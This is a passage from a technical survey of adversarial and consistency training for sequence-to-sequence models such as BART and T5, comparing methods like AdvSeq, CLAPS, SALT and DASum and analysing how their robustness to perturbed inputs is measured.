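- Robustness to source changes should shrink the drop from clean to altered sources, even when the decoder reads the reference.
- Less overfitting should raise all four scores.

In Cheng and colleagues' own explanation, which combines the first two effects, an altered source word causes one wrong output word, and that error causes more. If they are right, training with perturbed decoder inputs would reduce the damage from altered sources only when the decoder reads tokens it generated itself.

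Parts of this test have been run for scheduled sampling, all with models trained from scratch. Korakakis and Vlachos found the pattern expected if scheduled sampling repairs exposure bias, as the model did better when given its own tokens and much worse when given the reference. Takase and Kiyono replaced 10% of source words with random ones. Their larger model fell from 26.88 to 17.80 BLEU with standard training, and from 26.99 to 17.93 with scheduled sampling. The drops of 9.08 and 9.06 points are nearly identical, so training on the decoder's own mistakes did not make the model more robust to source changes. This is not surprising, because a model that relies more on the source is less protected when the source is wrong.

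AdvGen and AdvGrad may behave differently, since they choose decoder changes for their effect on the loss. Cheng and colleagues tested AdvGen on noisy source sentences, and Wu and colleagues tested AdvSeq on attacked inputs. Both groups perturbed the source and target sides together in training, so their results cannot show whether the decoder perturbations contribute to robustness. In dialogue, Wu and colleagues also report that AdvSeq lowered the perplexity of reference replies from 10.9 to 9.8 on unaltered inputs. This is their one score for which the decoder reads the reference, so reducing exposure bias would not explain the gain, but any of AdvSeq's perturbations could have caused it. A test on unfamiliar kinds of text would also be useful, because Wang and Sennrich found that reducing exposure bias helped there but did not improve ordinary scores.

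### Contrastive learning with perturbed decoder states

CLAPS, which Lee and colleagues developed for pretrained T5, also aims to reduce exposure bias, but it perturbs the decoder's hidden states instead, the vectors from which the model computes its word probabilities. It also trains the model to distinguish good perturbed states from bad ones.

The method passes the encoder and decoder vectors through a small extra layer, then averages the encoder vectors to represent the source and the decoder vectors to represent the target. Training raises the cosine similarity between a source and its own target and lowers the similarity to wrong targets. The simplest wrong targets are references for other sources in the same batch, but a pretrained model can already distinguish most of these from the correct target.

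The loss compares $e^{s/0.1}$ for each similarity $s$. If the right target has a similarity of 0.9 and a random one 0.5, the right one outweighs it by about 55 to 1, and the model has little left to learn. Against a wrong target with a similarity of 0.88, the ratio is only 1.2 to 1. CLAPS therefore builds difficult examples from the hidden states $H$ of the reference:

1. An **imposter** is a wrong target close to the right one. CLAPS takes one gradient step of length $\epsilon$ that makes the reference less probable.
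2. A **distant target** is a right target far from the source. CLAPS takes a step of length $\eta$ that makes the target's vector less similar to the source's, then a second step of the same length to bring the word probabilities back towards the originals.

Lee and colleagues describe the first perturbation as small and the second as large, but they set $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ both to 3.0 in translation and both to 1.0 in summarisation. The difference comes from the direction of the steps and the extra step.

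They converted the perturbed states back to words to see what the states represented. For a summary about an ancient board game found in a Chinese tomb, the distant target replaced "found" with "discovered", while the imposter decoded to "America's gained vast Africa most well geographical countries". Such nonsense may be close to the reference in vector space, but a fine-tuned model is more likely to produce a fluent summary with one wrong name.

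They fine-tuned T5-small, a small pretrained version of T5, on three tasks:

| Training | Romanian–English, BLEU | XSum, ROUGE-L | Question writing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 32.43 | 29.16 | 21.00 |
| Random noise on embeddings (R3F) | 32.99 | 29.76 | 20.97 |
| Contrast with random targets | 32.03 | 29.41 | 20.91 |
| Contrast with imposters | 32.55 | 30.74 | 21.25 |
| Contrast with distant targets | 33.50 | 30.42 | 21.38 |
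| CLAPS (imposters and distant targets) | 33.96 | 30.59 | 21.55 |

Distant targets helped more in translation, and imposters slightly more in summarisation. CLAPS improved the network more without pretraining (by 2.27 BLEU points in translation and 1.73 ROUGE-L points on XSum) than with it (1.53 and 1.43). In a blind comparison of 20 summaries and 20 questions, 70% of judges preferred the summaries from CLAPS to those from standard fine-tuning, and 85% preferred its questions.

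These gains are weak evidence that CLAPS reduces exposure bias. Throughout training, the decoder still reads the correct reference, and CLAPS changes its hidden states only after it has read the reference, so it never has to continue from a wrong word. Lee and colleagues also report no tests on altered inputs.

Where the perturbation is applied seems to matter less than what the model learns from it. AdvGrad performed poorly when Wu and colleagues moved its perturbation to the decoder's final output, because only the last operation had to be robust to it. CLAPS perturbs the same output, but its contrastive loss also depends on the unperturbed encoder and decoder vectors, so it trains the layers below.

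Later contrastive methods train on whole wrong outputs. In *Alleviating Exposure Bias via Contrastive Learning for Abstractive Text Summarization*, Sun and Li (2021) lower the probability of low-quality summaries while raising that of the reference, and report improvements on several datasets. CLIFF (2021) builds incorrect summaries with hand-written rules, for example by regenerating names. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained BART with CLIFF, ROUGE-L rose from 40.79 to 41.02 on CNN/DailyMail but fell from 36.88 to 36.43 on XSum.

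## The training loss and the order of operations in one step

Training on a perturbed example requires a target. AdvGen and FreeLB use the reference output, while AdvSeq uses the model's own predictions for the unperturbed example. For fine-tuned BART, the choice of target may matter more than how carefully the attack searches for a perturbation.

### Fitting the reference or matching the clean prediction

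For an altered source $x'$ and decoder input $z'$, the likelihood loss is, as before,

$$L_{\text{likelihood}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid z'_{\le t},\, x')$$

A consistency loss replaces the reference with the model's predictions for the clean example:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid z_{\le t},\, x)\;\|\;p(\cdot \mid z'_{\le t},\, x')\big)$$

The dot stands for every word in the vocabulary. The consistency loss therefore compares whole distributions, while the likelihood loss depends only on the probability of the reference word.

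Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the reference continues "A light" with "aircraft". On the clean article, the model gives "aircraft" 0.60, "plane" 0.35 and "helicopter" 0.05. "Plane" would also be correct, but "helicopter" would not. Here are three possible predictions for an altered article:

| "aircraft" | "plane" | "helicopter" | Likelihood loss | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
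| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The likelihood loss is the same in the first two rows, although in the second row probability has moved from a synonym to a factual error. The consistency loss penalises that change, but it also penalises the third row, where the probability of the reference word has risen.

The two losses also have different gradients with respect to a word's score before the softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities). With the clean prediction $p$ held fixed and $p'$ as the altered prediction, the gradient of the consistency loss for word $k$ is $p'_k - p_k$. The gradient of the likelihood loss is $p'_k - 1$ for the reference word and $p'_k$ for every other word. In the first row, the consistency gradient is zero, while the likelihood gradient is (−0.40, 0.35, 0.05). Training on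 the likelihood loss would push the score of the synonym "plane" down seven times as hard as that of the error "helicopter", because the synonym is seven times as probable.

### Arguments for a consistency loss

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* that BERT's pretraining treats the hidden word as the only right answer, although other words would often fit equally well. They report that pretraining benefits from a heavier consistency loss, and give it a weight of 10 in pretraining and 1 in fine-tuning. The case against a single right answer should be even stronger for summaries, since one article can have many good ones. But methods like AdvSeq still train the model to reproduce the reference summary from the clean example, so the consistency loss only avoids training it towards the same wording a second time.

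Another argument for building the perturbation from the KL gradient is that it avoids label leaking, because that gradient does not use the reference. The gradient of the likelihood loss depends on the correct word, so a perturbation built from it carries information about that word. A model could learn to infer the word from the direction of the perturbation, which would be useless on test data.

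Sato and colleagues give this explanation for their results comparing the two losses on English–German translation models trained from scratch. With both inputs perturbed, the Transformer scored 29.61 BLEU with the likelihood loss and 30.13 with the consistency loss, and the recurrent network scored 28.47 and 29.47. The consistency loss did better in ten of twelve comparisons, though they call its advantage consistent. On a second test set, the recurrent network did better with the likelihood loss when they perturbed only one of its inputs. They also used each loss both to build the perturbations and to train on them, so the results cannot separate the effect of label leaking from that of the training target.

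Training can also combine the two losses. Adding the likelihood loss to the consistency loss raised six of Sato and colleagues' eight Transformer scores across four translation directions. When they enlarged the training data with machine-translated sentence pairs, the same addition raised only two of eight.

The choice of loss may matter less for classification, where an example usually has one right label. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a pretrained encoder scored 57.53 on a logical reasoning task with either FreeLB or a KL consistency loss. The FreeLB version also included another loss term, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this choice.

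### When the clean prediction is wrong

A consistency loss can preserve mistakes. Suppose the correct word is "aircraft", but on the clean article the model gives "helicopter" a probability of 0.80, "aircraft" 0.15 and "plane" 0.05. If altering the article reverses the first two probabilities, the prediction becomes correct but the consistency loss is 1.09. Repeating the original probabilities would give a consistency loss of 0. The likelihood loss is lower for the correct prediction (0.22) than for the repeated mistake (1.90).

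Miyato and colleagues accepted this risk when they introduced virtual adversarial training. The true distribution over answers is unknown, so they replaced it with the model's current prediction, which they call a "virtual" label. They expect this to be a good approximation when there are many labelled examples, but it may be a poor one early in training. Liu and colleagues train with the standard loss first and add the consistency loss later. They do this because the consistency loss takes more computation, but it also avoids relying on the model's early predictions.

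The danger is greatest when no other term in the objective depends on a correct answer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as any procedure that encourages similar outputs for related inputs without labelled targets. A model could satisfy such an objective by giving the same bad answer every time. AdvSeq's likelihood loss on clean examples guards against this, but only to the extent that the references are correct. If a WIKIPERSON biography makes an unsupported claim, a consistency loss would encourage the model to repeat that claim for altered tables too.

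Results also depend on whether training can change the clean prediction. Miyato and colleagues hold it fixed, so only the altered prediction changes. In *Bi-SimCut* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2022), the gradient passes through both predictions, and each moves towards the other. Their method, SimCut, sets the embeddings of about 5% of tokens to zero at random and applies a KL loss. On German–English, with models trained from scratch, stopping the gradient through the clean prediction lowered SimCut from 37.81 to 36.91 BLEU, while allowing it through both predictions raised virtual adversarial training from 35.52 to 36.26. In either case, the KL term measures only how much the two predictions differ, not which one is right.

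### One AdvSeq step

Wu and colleagues process each batch of training examples in the following order. All the operations before the last use the same weights.

1. Run BART on the clean example, then run it again with small random noise added to the embeddings of both inputs.
2. Compute the first loss, which is the likelihood loss on the clean example plus the KL divergence, in both directions, between the clean and noisy predictions.
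3. Backpropagate this loss to get gradients for the weights and the embeddings. Save half of the weight gradient without updating the weights.
4. Use the embedding gradients to build two samples. AdvGrad shifts the embeddings in both inputs, and AdvSwap replaces tokens in the encoder's input.
5. Run BART on each sample. The AdvSwap sample keeps the original decoder input.
6. Compute the second loss, the sum of the two samples' KL divergences from the clean predictions. For tables, the AdvSwap part covers only the words in the sampled spans.
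7. Backpropagate the second loss and add half of its weight gradient to the saved half.
8. Update the weights once with the sum.

The step therefore lowers the following total, where each KL term compares the clean predictions with those for one altered version:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(x, y, \theta) + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{noise}} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{AdvGrad}} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{AdvSwap}}\big]$$

Only the first of the four terms contains the reference. The gradients of the two losses may have opposite signs for any single weight. If the first loss gives a gradient of 0.4 and the second gives −0.1, the combined gradient is 0.15. Plain gradient descent would still lower the weight, but by less than if the second gradient were zero.

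Wu and colleagues count three more forward passes and one more backward pass than standard fine-tuning needs. That count leaves no room for a second pass over the clean example, so the clean predictions in step 6 must come from step 1. Unless the code keeps the whole first computation in memory, these predictions act as fixed targets in the second loss, as in virtual adversarial training. Wu and colleagues do not specify whether the targets are fixed, and the results from Gao and colleagues suggest that this choice could affect quality.

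### What AdvSeq takes from FreeLB

The saved gradient comes from FreeLB. An ordinary multi-step attack runs a forward and a backward pass for each step of its search. Each backward pass could also provide a weight gradient at almost no extra cost, but standard adversarial training uses only the gradient for the final perturbation. Zhu and colleagues average the weight gradients from all $K$ search steps and then make one update:

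$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_\theta L(x+\delta_t,\, y,\, \theta)$$

With three search steps, a batch of 32 examples has the effect of a batch of 96, with three perturbed versions of each example. FreeAT, an earlier method, updates the weights after every search step, so its next perturbation starts from a gradient computed for the old weights. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by updating the weights only after all the search steps are finished.

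Averaging also seems to make models more robust than using only the final perturbation. After fine-tuning RoBERTa on three language-understanding tasks, Zhu and colleagues searched for the largest increase in loss near each test example. On all three tasks, the median increase was lower with FreeLB than with standard multi-step adversarial training. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the median was 0.00030 for FreeLB, 0.00047 for multi-step training and 0.00051 for standard fine-tuning.

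FreeLB's published algorithm never uses the last perturbation, $\delta_K$, to compute a weight gradient, so with a single search step the model would train only on the random starting noise. AdvSeq runs a second pass with the perturbation from its one search step, which makes its schedule resemble FreeLB with two steps. AdvSeq also adds the word swaps and a clean likelihood term, and it uses consistency losses where FreeLB uses the reference labels.

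### The result without the KL term

Wu and colleagues tested the importance of the KL loss by removing it from AdvGrad on XSum:

| Training of pretrained BART | ROUGE-L | FactCC | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 36.88 | 23.64 | 45.89 |
| AdvGrad | 37.81 | 23.49 | 47.82 |
| AdvGrad without KL | 36.89 | 23.13 | 45.90 |
| FreeLB | 36.89 | 23.13 | 45.90 |

Without KL, the improvement in ROUGE-L shrinks from 0.93 points to 0.01, and QuestEval also returns to the level of standard fine-tuning. AdvGrad did not improve FactCC even with KL.

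The last two rows are identical, including the ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores, so they probably report the same experiment. Deleting the KL term from AdvGrad's first loss would leave no gradient for the search for perturbations, and the natural replacement is a likelihood loss on the perturbed example, as in FreeLB. The ablation therefore changes both how training builds the perturbations and what the model learns from them. It is strong evidence for the KL version as a whole, but the two rows count as one comparison.

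Other results in the same experiments also suggest that the loss matters. R3F, which pairs random noise with a KL loss, scored higher on ROUGE-L than FreeLB, which uses gradient-based perturbations. But a likelihood loss can also help BART, since FreeAT reached 37.16. A consistency loss helped mBART, a multilingual relative of BART, without any adversarial search. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned mBART for German–English translation, SimCut raised its score from 38.5 to 39.3 BLEU.

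### Aligning the encoder with a discriminator

Both kinds of loss compare the model's final predictions. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues also trained the encoder to produce similar vectors for clean and altered sentences. They called the method adversarial stability training and used recurrent translation models without pretraining on unlabelled text. Its objective has three parts:

$$L_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha\, L_{\text{inv}}(x, x') + \beta\, L_{\text{noisy}}(x', y)$$

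The first and last are likelihood losses on the clean and altered sentences. The middle one comes from a discriminator, a small network that takes the encoder's vectors $H$ and estimates the probability $D(H)$ that they came from a clean sentence:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = -\log D(H_x) - \log\big(1 - D(H_{x'})\big)$$

The discriminator learns to lower this loss, while the encoder learns to raise it. Cheng and colleagues multiply the gradient by −1 before it updates the encoder, so one backward pass can train both. If the discriminator gives 0.9 for a clean sentence and 0.2 for an altered one, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33, or about 0.16 per sentence. If it can only guess, it gives 0.5 for both, and the loss averages 0.69 per sentence. After about 100,000 training iterations, the reported loss settled at around 0.68.

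"Adversarial" here refers to training the encoder against the discriminator. The perturbations are random and do not use gradients. One version adds noise to the embeddings, and the other replaces about a fifth of the words, choosing each replacement with a probability proportional to $e^{\cos}$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original word and its replacement.

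The formula for this rule barely favours words with similar meanings, although Cheng and colleagues say that the rule selects them. A cosine of 0.8 gives a word a weight of 2.2, compared with 1 for an unrelated word with a cosine of 0. With ten such synonyms and 30,000 unrelated words, fewer than one replacement in a thousand would be a synonym. Unless the code differs from the formula, most replacements changed the meaning while the target translation stayed the same.

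The word-replacement version still improved BLEU on the Chinese–English validation set:

| Losses used | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Clean likelihood | 41.38 |
| Clean likelihood and discriminator | 41.91 |
| Altered likelihood | 42.20 |
| Clean and altered likelihood | 42.93 |
| All three | 43.57 |

Most of the gain comes from the likelihood loss on altered sentences. This seems to conflict with the BART result, but random perturbations cannot leak the label, and a model without BART's pretraining may benefit more from extra training examples. Cheng and colleagues note that a KL loss could replace the likelihood loss on altered sentences but do not report testing it.

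Adding the discriminator to the two likelihood losses improved the score by 0.64 points. The discriminator is a looser constraint than KL because it does not compare each altered sentence with its own original. An encoder could fool it by mapping an altered sentence to the vectors of a different clean sentence, although the likelihood loss would discourage that. Training was also unstable. The models started from weights trained in the standard way, and their BLEU fell by as much as 7 points before recovering.

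For summarisation models, *AdvSumm* (2025) also works on the encoder's output, but adds gradient-based perturbations instead of training a discriminator. One aim is to keep summaries from becoming biased when details such as a person's name change.

### Differentiating through the attacker's response

The gradient-based methods described so far all treat the perturbation as a constant when they update the weights. But the perturbation depends on the weights, since a model with different weights would have different weak points. Zuo and colleagues include this dependence in SALT by treating training as a Stackelberg game, with the model as the leader and the attacker as the follower. The idea comes from economics, where the leader is a firm that anticipates how its competitor will respond.

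If $\ell_v$ is the consistency loss and $\delta(\theta)$ the perturbation that the attack finds for weights $\theta$, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} + \alpha\,\frac{\partial \ell_v}{\partial \theta} + \alpha\,\frac{\partial \ell_v}{\partial \delta}\,\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}$$

Standard adversarial training uses only the first two terms. The third term measures how a change in the weights would alter the attack. SALT computes it by differentiating through each step of the search, a technique known as unrolling.

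For example, suppose a model has a single weight $\theta = 2$ and a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta\delta)^2$. The attack starts at $\delta = 0.1$ and takes one gradient step of size 0.25, which brings it to 0.2. With the perturbation fixed at 0.2, the gradient for the weight is $2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.08$. But a smaller weight would also have shortened the attack's step, and the third term adds another 0.08 for this effect, which makes the full gradient 0.16, twice the standard one.

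Zuo and colleagues argue that standard attacks can be too strong, so the model fits the clean data poorly. They compared SALT with their own versions of earlier methods on three small translation datasets. SMART, which *SMART* (2019) introduced for fine-tuning pretrained models, combines an adversarial consistency loss with a limit on how far each update can move the model. None of the translation models here had any pretraining, and the BLEU scores are averages of three runs:

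| Training | German–English | English–Vietnamese | French–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.7 | 30.3 | 38.2 |
| Adversarial, likelihood loss | 34.8 | 31.0 | 38.8 |
| SMART | 35.5 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
| SALT | 36.8 | 32.8 | 39.7 |

On German–English, adversarial training with a likelihood loss gained only 0.1 points, while SMART gained 0.8 and SALT gained 2.1. SMART's score fell steadily as the perturbation radius grew from 0.01 to 0.5, while SALT's stayed stable over a wide range. This fits the explanation that standard attacks become too strong. On a much larger English–German dataset, SALT beat SMART by only 0.5 points.

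SimCut achieved a larger gain on the same German–English dataset without any attack. Gao and colleagues' standard model scored 34.99, and their SimCut model scored 37.81, 2.8 points higher. This suggests that a translation model can gain as much from a well-designed consistency loss as from adversarial training, but it does not show that SimCut is better, because the two groups used different code and settings.

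SALT has also worked with a pretrained encoder. BERT averaged 84.5 on GLUE's development data with SALT, compared with 83.8 with SMART and 81.5 with standard fine-tuning. Zuo and colleagues did not test SALT on a pretrained encoder-decoder such as BART. The more recent *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* keeps the simpler design for BART and a version of T5. It adds a penalty to the standard loss for differences in meaning between the clean and perturbed outputs, and uses R3F and SMART as baselines.

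## What training does to sensitivity on changed inputs

A model can score higher on noisy inputs without being any less sensitive to noise. Suppose one translation model scores 40 BLEU on clean sentences and 30 on noisy ones, while a second scores 43 and 33. The second is better on both, but both models lose 10 points on noisy sentences. A third model that scores 40 and 35 is less sensitive to noise, because it loses only 5 points.

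If $s(n)$ is a model's score at noise level $n$, its fall is $F(n) = s(0) - s(n)$. The lead of an adversarially trained model A over a standard model S then has two parts:

$$s_A(n) - s_S(n) = \big[s_A(0) - s_S(0)\big] + \big[F_S(n) - F_A(n)\big]$$

The first bracket measures the gain in clean quality, and the second measures the reduction in sensitivity. Comparing only the noisy scores mixes these two effects. A model with a higher clean score can lose more points, so it helps to also look at the drop as a share of the clean score.

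### Similar words in translation

Cheng and colleagues tested AdvGen on noisy versions of their Chinese–English validation set. They replaced a random share of the words in each sentence with words with similar embeddings, made 100 noisy versions of every sentence this way, and kept the one that a language model scored as most natural. All the translation models were trained from scratch. The drops in BLEU given below are calculated from the published scores.

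| Training | Clean | 15% of words replaced | Fall | Share of clean score lost | Agreement with own clean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.59 | 35.71 | 8.88 | 19.9% | 52.50 |
| Embedding perturbation | 45.11 | 36.44 | 8.67 | 19.2% | 53.51 |
| Adversarial stability training | 45.78 | 38.46 | 7.32 | 16.0% | 56.11 |
| AdvGen | 46.95 | 39.89 | 7.06 | 15.0% | 60.70 |

AdvGen leads standard training by 4.18 points on the noisy sentences. It already leads by 2.36 points on clean sentences, and the other 1.82 points come from its score dropping less when the input is noisy. Embedding perturbation leads standard training by 0.73 points on the noisy sentences, of which only 0.21 come from a smaller drop. Each score comes from a single trained model, so a difference that small could be chance.

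Adversarial stability training, the group's 2018 method, replaces words at random and trains the encoder against a discriminator. Its score falls almost as little as AdvGen's, and slightly less when 10% of the words are replaced (5.20 points against 5.24). By this measure, choosing the replacements with a gradient did little to reduce sensitivity.

The results differ in the last column, which measures agreement by using BLEU to compare a model's output on noisy input with its own output on clean input. Every model would score 100 without noise, so clean quality does not directly affect the score. AdvGen is well ahead of stability training on this measure. The two measures can disagree because any change in wording lowers agreement, even a harmless one. In one of the paper's examples, a Chinese word for "close" is replaced by a synonym. The standard model then changes "China and Russia" to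 "the two countries". AdvGen keeps the names but changes "reflects" to "embodied", which lowers its agreement somewhat but barely changes the meaning.

The test noise also resembles AdvGen's training data, since a language model helps pick plausible substitute words in both. The embedding-perturbation model never trained on replaced words. Cheng and colleagues also tuned AdvGen's settings on the same validation set.

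### Random words in translation

Takase and Kiyono used harsher noise. They replaced words in English sentences with words drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, then translated the result into German with larger Transformers trained from scratch. These are average BLEU scores over seven test sets:

| Training | Clean | 10% of words replaced | Fall | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
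| Standard | 26.88 | 17.80 | 9.08 | 33.8% |
| Embedding perturbation | 27.34 | 18.08 | 9.26 | 33.9% |
| Word dropout | 27.52 | 18.56 | 8.96 | 32.6% |
| Random replacement | 27.57 | 18.93 | 8.64 | 31.3% |
| Similar-word replacement | 27.37 | 23.13 | 4.24 | 15.5% |
| Similar-word replacement and word dropout | 27.57 | 23.58 | 3.99 | 14.5% |

Takase and Kiyono conclude that every perturbation improved robustness, because every model trained with one scores higher on noisy inputs than the standard model. For embedding perturbation, the higher score doesn't show lower sensitivity. That model translates somewhat better but is just as sensitive to replaced words: it leads by 0.46 points on unchanged inputs and by only 0.28 when words are replaced, so its score falls slightly further than the standard model's.

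One likely reason is that a random word's embedding can lie far outside the small region covered in training. Cheng and colleagues' test used similar words, whose embeddings should lie closer to the originals, but embedding perturbation barely reduced the drop in that test either.

Similar-word replacement more than halved the fall, while random replacement reduced it by only 0.44 points. A match between training noise and test noise doesn't explain this difference, because random replacement is the closer match. By the end of training, it replaces about 10% of tokens with uniformly random ones, exactly as the harshest test does. The advantage of similar-word replacement appears on all seven test sets and again when word dropout is added, so it is probably not due to chance.

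It is also unclear how similar the replacements were to the original words. The method gives each candidate a weight of $e^d$, where $d$ is the dot product of its embedding with that of the original word, and the original word is itself a candidate. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words whose embeddings are unrelated to each other and have length 1, the original word gets a weight of 2.7 and every other word gets 1, so the choice is almost uniformly random. If the embeddings have length 4 instead, the original word gets a weight of about 8.9 million, and the method keeps it more than 99% of the time. Takase and Kiyono do not report the embedding lengths or explain why the method works so well against random words.

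This test also rewards models for ignoring randomly substituted words or guessing the originals. With 10% replacement, about 93% of 25-word sentences contain at least one random word, which often changes the meaning. The reference translation stays the same, so a faithful translation of the altered sentence gets a lower BLEU score.

### Scrambled words

Michel and colleagues trained against gradient-guided attacks and then measured the relative score decrease, which isolates the fall. Their recurrent translation models had no pretraining. At every training step, they chose three replacements per sentence and minimised

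$$(1-\alpha)\,L(x, y) + \alpha\, L(\hat{x}, y)$$

where $L$ is the likelihood loss and $\hat{x}$ the attacked sentence. With $\alpha = 1$ the model trains only on attacked sentences. The table gives the percentage of the chrF score that each model lost under the letter-swap attack.

| Training | Czech–English | German–English | French–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.11 | 24.94 | 23.60 |
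| Unrestricted word swaps, α = 1 | 25.99 | 26.24 | 25.67 |
| Letter swaps, α = 0.5 | 20.41 | 20.24 | 16.08 |
| Letter swaps, α = 1 | 16.46 | 17.19 | 15.72 |

Training on letter swaps alone cut the loss by about a third in all three language pairs, with little effect on quality on clean inputs. Training on unrestricted word swaps made the models slightly more vulnerable to letter swaps than standard training did.

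The result may not carry over to BART. These models use whole words, and the attack ensures that every scrambled word, such as "Puorquoi", is outside the vocabulary and reaches the network as the same "unknown" symbol. The training therefore mostly teaches the model to translate despite a missing word, much as word dropout does. BART would split "Puorquoi" into several pieces from its vocabulary, which could mislead it in ways that an "unknown" symbol cannot.

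### Pretrained BART in summarisation and dialogue

Wu and colleagues compared AdvSeq with three other systems on inputs altered by the word-swap attack, which had made standard fine-tuned BART perform worse on all three tasks. They chart the results for summarisation and dialogue. AdvSeq's scores fell the least and were the best on almost every measure, so it seems both to raise performance and to reduce the drop caused by the attack.

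The paper's strongest claim concerns Hit@1 in dialogue, the share of conversations in which the model ranks a consistent reply first. The attack lowered Hit@1 from 37.64% to 35.62% for standard BART, a drop of about 40 of the 2,000 test conversations, but did not lower it for AdvSeq.

A stable ranking is less useful if it is poor to begin with. Each conversation comes with ten consistent and ten contradictory replies. If those are the only candidates, choosing at random would give a Hit@1 of 50. Standard BART scores below that, and AdvSeq scores only 38.7 on clean inputs. Standard BART also assigns the contradictory replies a higher probability on average, with a perplexity of 16.15 against 22.08 for the consistent ones.

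The paper's examples show mixed results. When the attack caused BART to place China's internet court in South Korea, AdvSeq kept it in China. But both models invented a birth in Rio de Janeiro when given an altered table about the diplomat Achille Raffray. When given the altered table about Adam Darski, AdvSeq added a 2006 debut album that is not in the table.

Chen and colleagues fine-tune BART for summarisation with a method called DASum, which changes both the encoder and decoder inputs. On the encoder side, they add articles altered by their own word-swap attack. They also insert human errors, such as misspellings, at a rate of 30%.

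On the decoder side, DASum builds a soft version of each input token. It averages the embeddings of all the words in the vocabulary, weighted by how probable the model considers them. It then runs both the real and the soft tokens through the decoder and mixes their hidden states at a randomly chosen layer $k$:

$$\tilde{h}^k = 0.7\,h^k + 0.3\,\hat{h}^k$$

Here $h^k$ comes from the real tokens and $\hat{h}^k$ from the soft ones. The loss adds up the likelihoods for the original article, the attacked article and the mixed decoder states. A consistency loss keeps the predictions for both kinds of altered example close to those for the original.

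These are the scores on test articles altered by the same attack. R3F trains with random noise, and SSTIA with mixed decoder inputs.

| Training | Gigaword, ROUGE-1 | Gigaword, QuestEval | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 | CNN/DailyMail, QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BART | 35.23 | 22.37 | 36.45 | 19.76 |
| R3F | 35.69 | 23.42 | 37.28 | 20.01 |
| SSTIA | 36.55 | 23.76 | 37.49 | 20.21 |
| DASum | 38.15 | 28.17 | 42.17 | 27.14 |

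Chen and colleagues report that DASum's scores also fall the least on every metric, but they show most of the clean scores only in a chart. A rough check on CNN/DailyMail supports their claim. R3F's average ROUGE falls by 7.33 to 28.36 on changed inputs, while DASum averages 33.10. DASum would have needed a clean average of about 40.4 to fall as far as R3F, but the best method in Wu and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset averages 36.2. If DASum's clean score was similar, it lost only about 3 points.

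The same seems to hold on Gigaword. DASum lost 2.22 ROUGE-2 points, about 11% of its clean score of 20.75. ProphetNet, another pretrained encoder-decoder, scored 15.87 under attack. Takase and Kiyono list its published clean score as 20.42, which would make its loss 4.55 points, or 22%. The two clean scores are almost equal, so nearly all of DASum's lead under attack comes from its smaller loss.

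The attack also changed DASum's hidden states less than BART's. Across 20 pairs of original and attacked articles, the last decoder layer's hidden states differed by an average distance of 1.9 for DASum and 2.5 for BART.

Chen and colleagues then replaced a growing share of the Gigaword words with real human misspellings, and DASum's performance again fell the least. One garbled article described overcrowding and "lick of illumination" at "konkola stadiom" in Zambia. SSTIA's summary dropped the overcrowding and reported injured football fans, while DASum produced the same summary as it had for the clean text. But DASum had trained on both kinds of test noise and the other models had not, so some of its advantage must come from familiarity with the noise.

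Removing the likelihood loss on attacked articles lowered DASum's ROUGE-1 on attacked Gigaword from 38.15 to 36.71, still 1.48 points above standard BART. The consistency loss still used the attacked articles, so this experiment does not show how robust the model would be to an attack absent from its training.

### Whether the attack targets the trained model

An attack designed for one model is weaker against another, even if the second is no more robust. For example, two equally good summarisers might each fail on 10% of word swaps, with no connection between their failures. If an attacker searches for swaps that break the first and keeps only those, the first fails on all of them and the second on just 10%, so the second looks ten times as robust. Real models share many weaknesses, so the actual distortion is smaller. To avoid it, researchers have to rerun the search against each trained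 model.

Wu and colleagues do not say whether they searched for new attacks against AdvSeq. Their published examples show BART and AdvSeq responding to identical attacked inputs, which suggests that they built the attacks against BART and reused them. The search selects inputs that make BART fail, so reuse would put standard BART at a clear disadvantage. AdvSeq's losses could then be smaller partly because nobody had searched for inputs that make it fail.

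Chen and colleagues' examples also show SSTIA and DASum on the same attacked texts. Reusing the texts matters less here because their attack does not check the resulting summaries when choosing swaps. They also added a fixed set of attacked articles to DASum's training data, whereas AdvGen and AdvSeq create new samples during training as the model's weaknesses change.

Michel and colleagues' letter-swap attack uses the gradients of the model under attack, and they describe their results as robustness to such attacks, so they probably generated new attacks against each trained model. That makes their reduction of about a third the most convincing of these results against a real adversary, although it comes from word-based models without pretraining. The other two translation studies add noise without searching for the errors that most harm a model, so their results estimate how a model handles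 arbitrary errors but not how it would handle the worst ones.

### From one kind of noise to another

Users make errors that no training set covers, so it matters whether robustness to one kind of change extends to others. Michel and colleagues found no transfer from word swaps to letter swaps, but Takase and Kiyono found strong transfer from replacing words with similar ones to replacing them with random ones. The tests on BART provide little evidence either way, because AdvSeq was trained on gradient-guided word swaps and then tested on word swaps, and DASum was trained on both kinds of change used to test it. Neither model was tested on paraphrases, and Chen and colleagues list changes to whole sentences and documents as a gap in their work.

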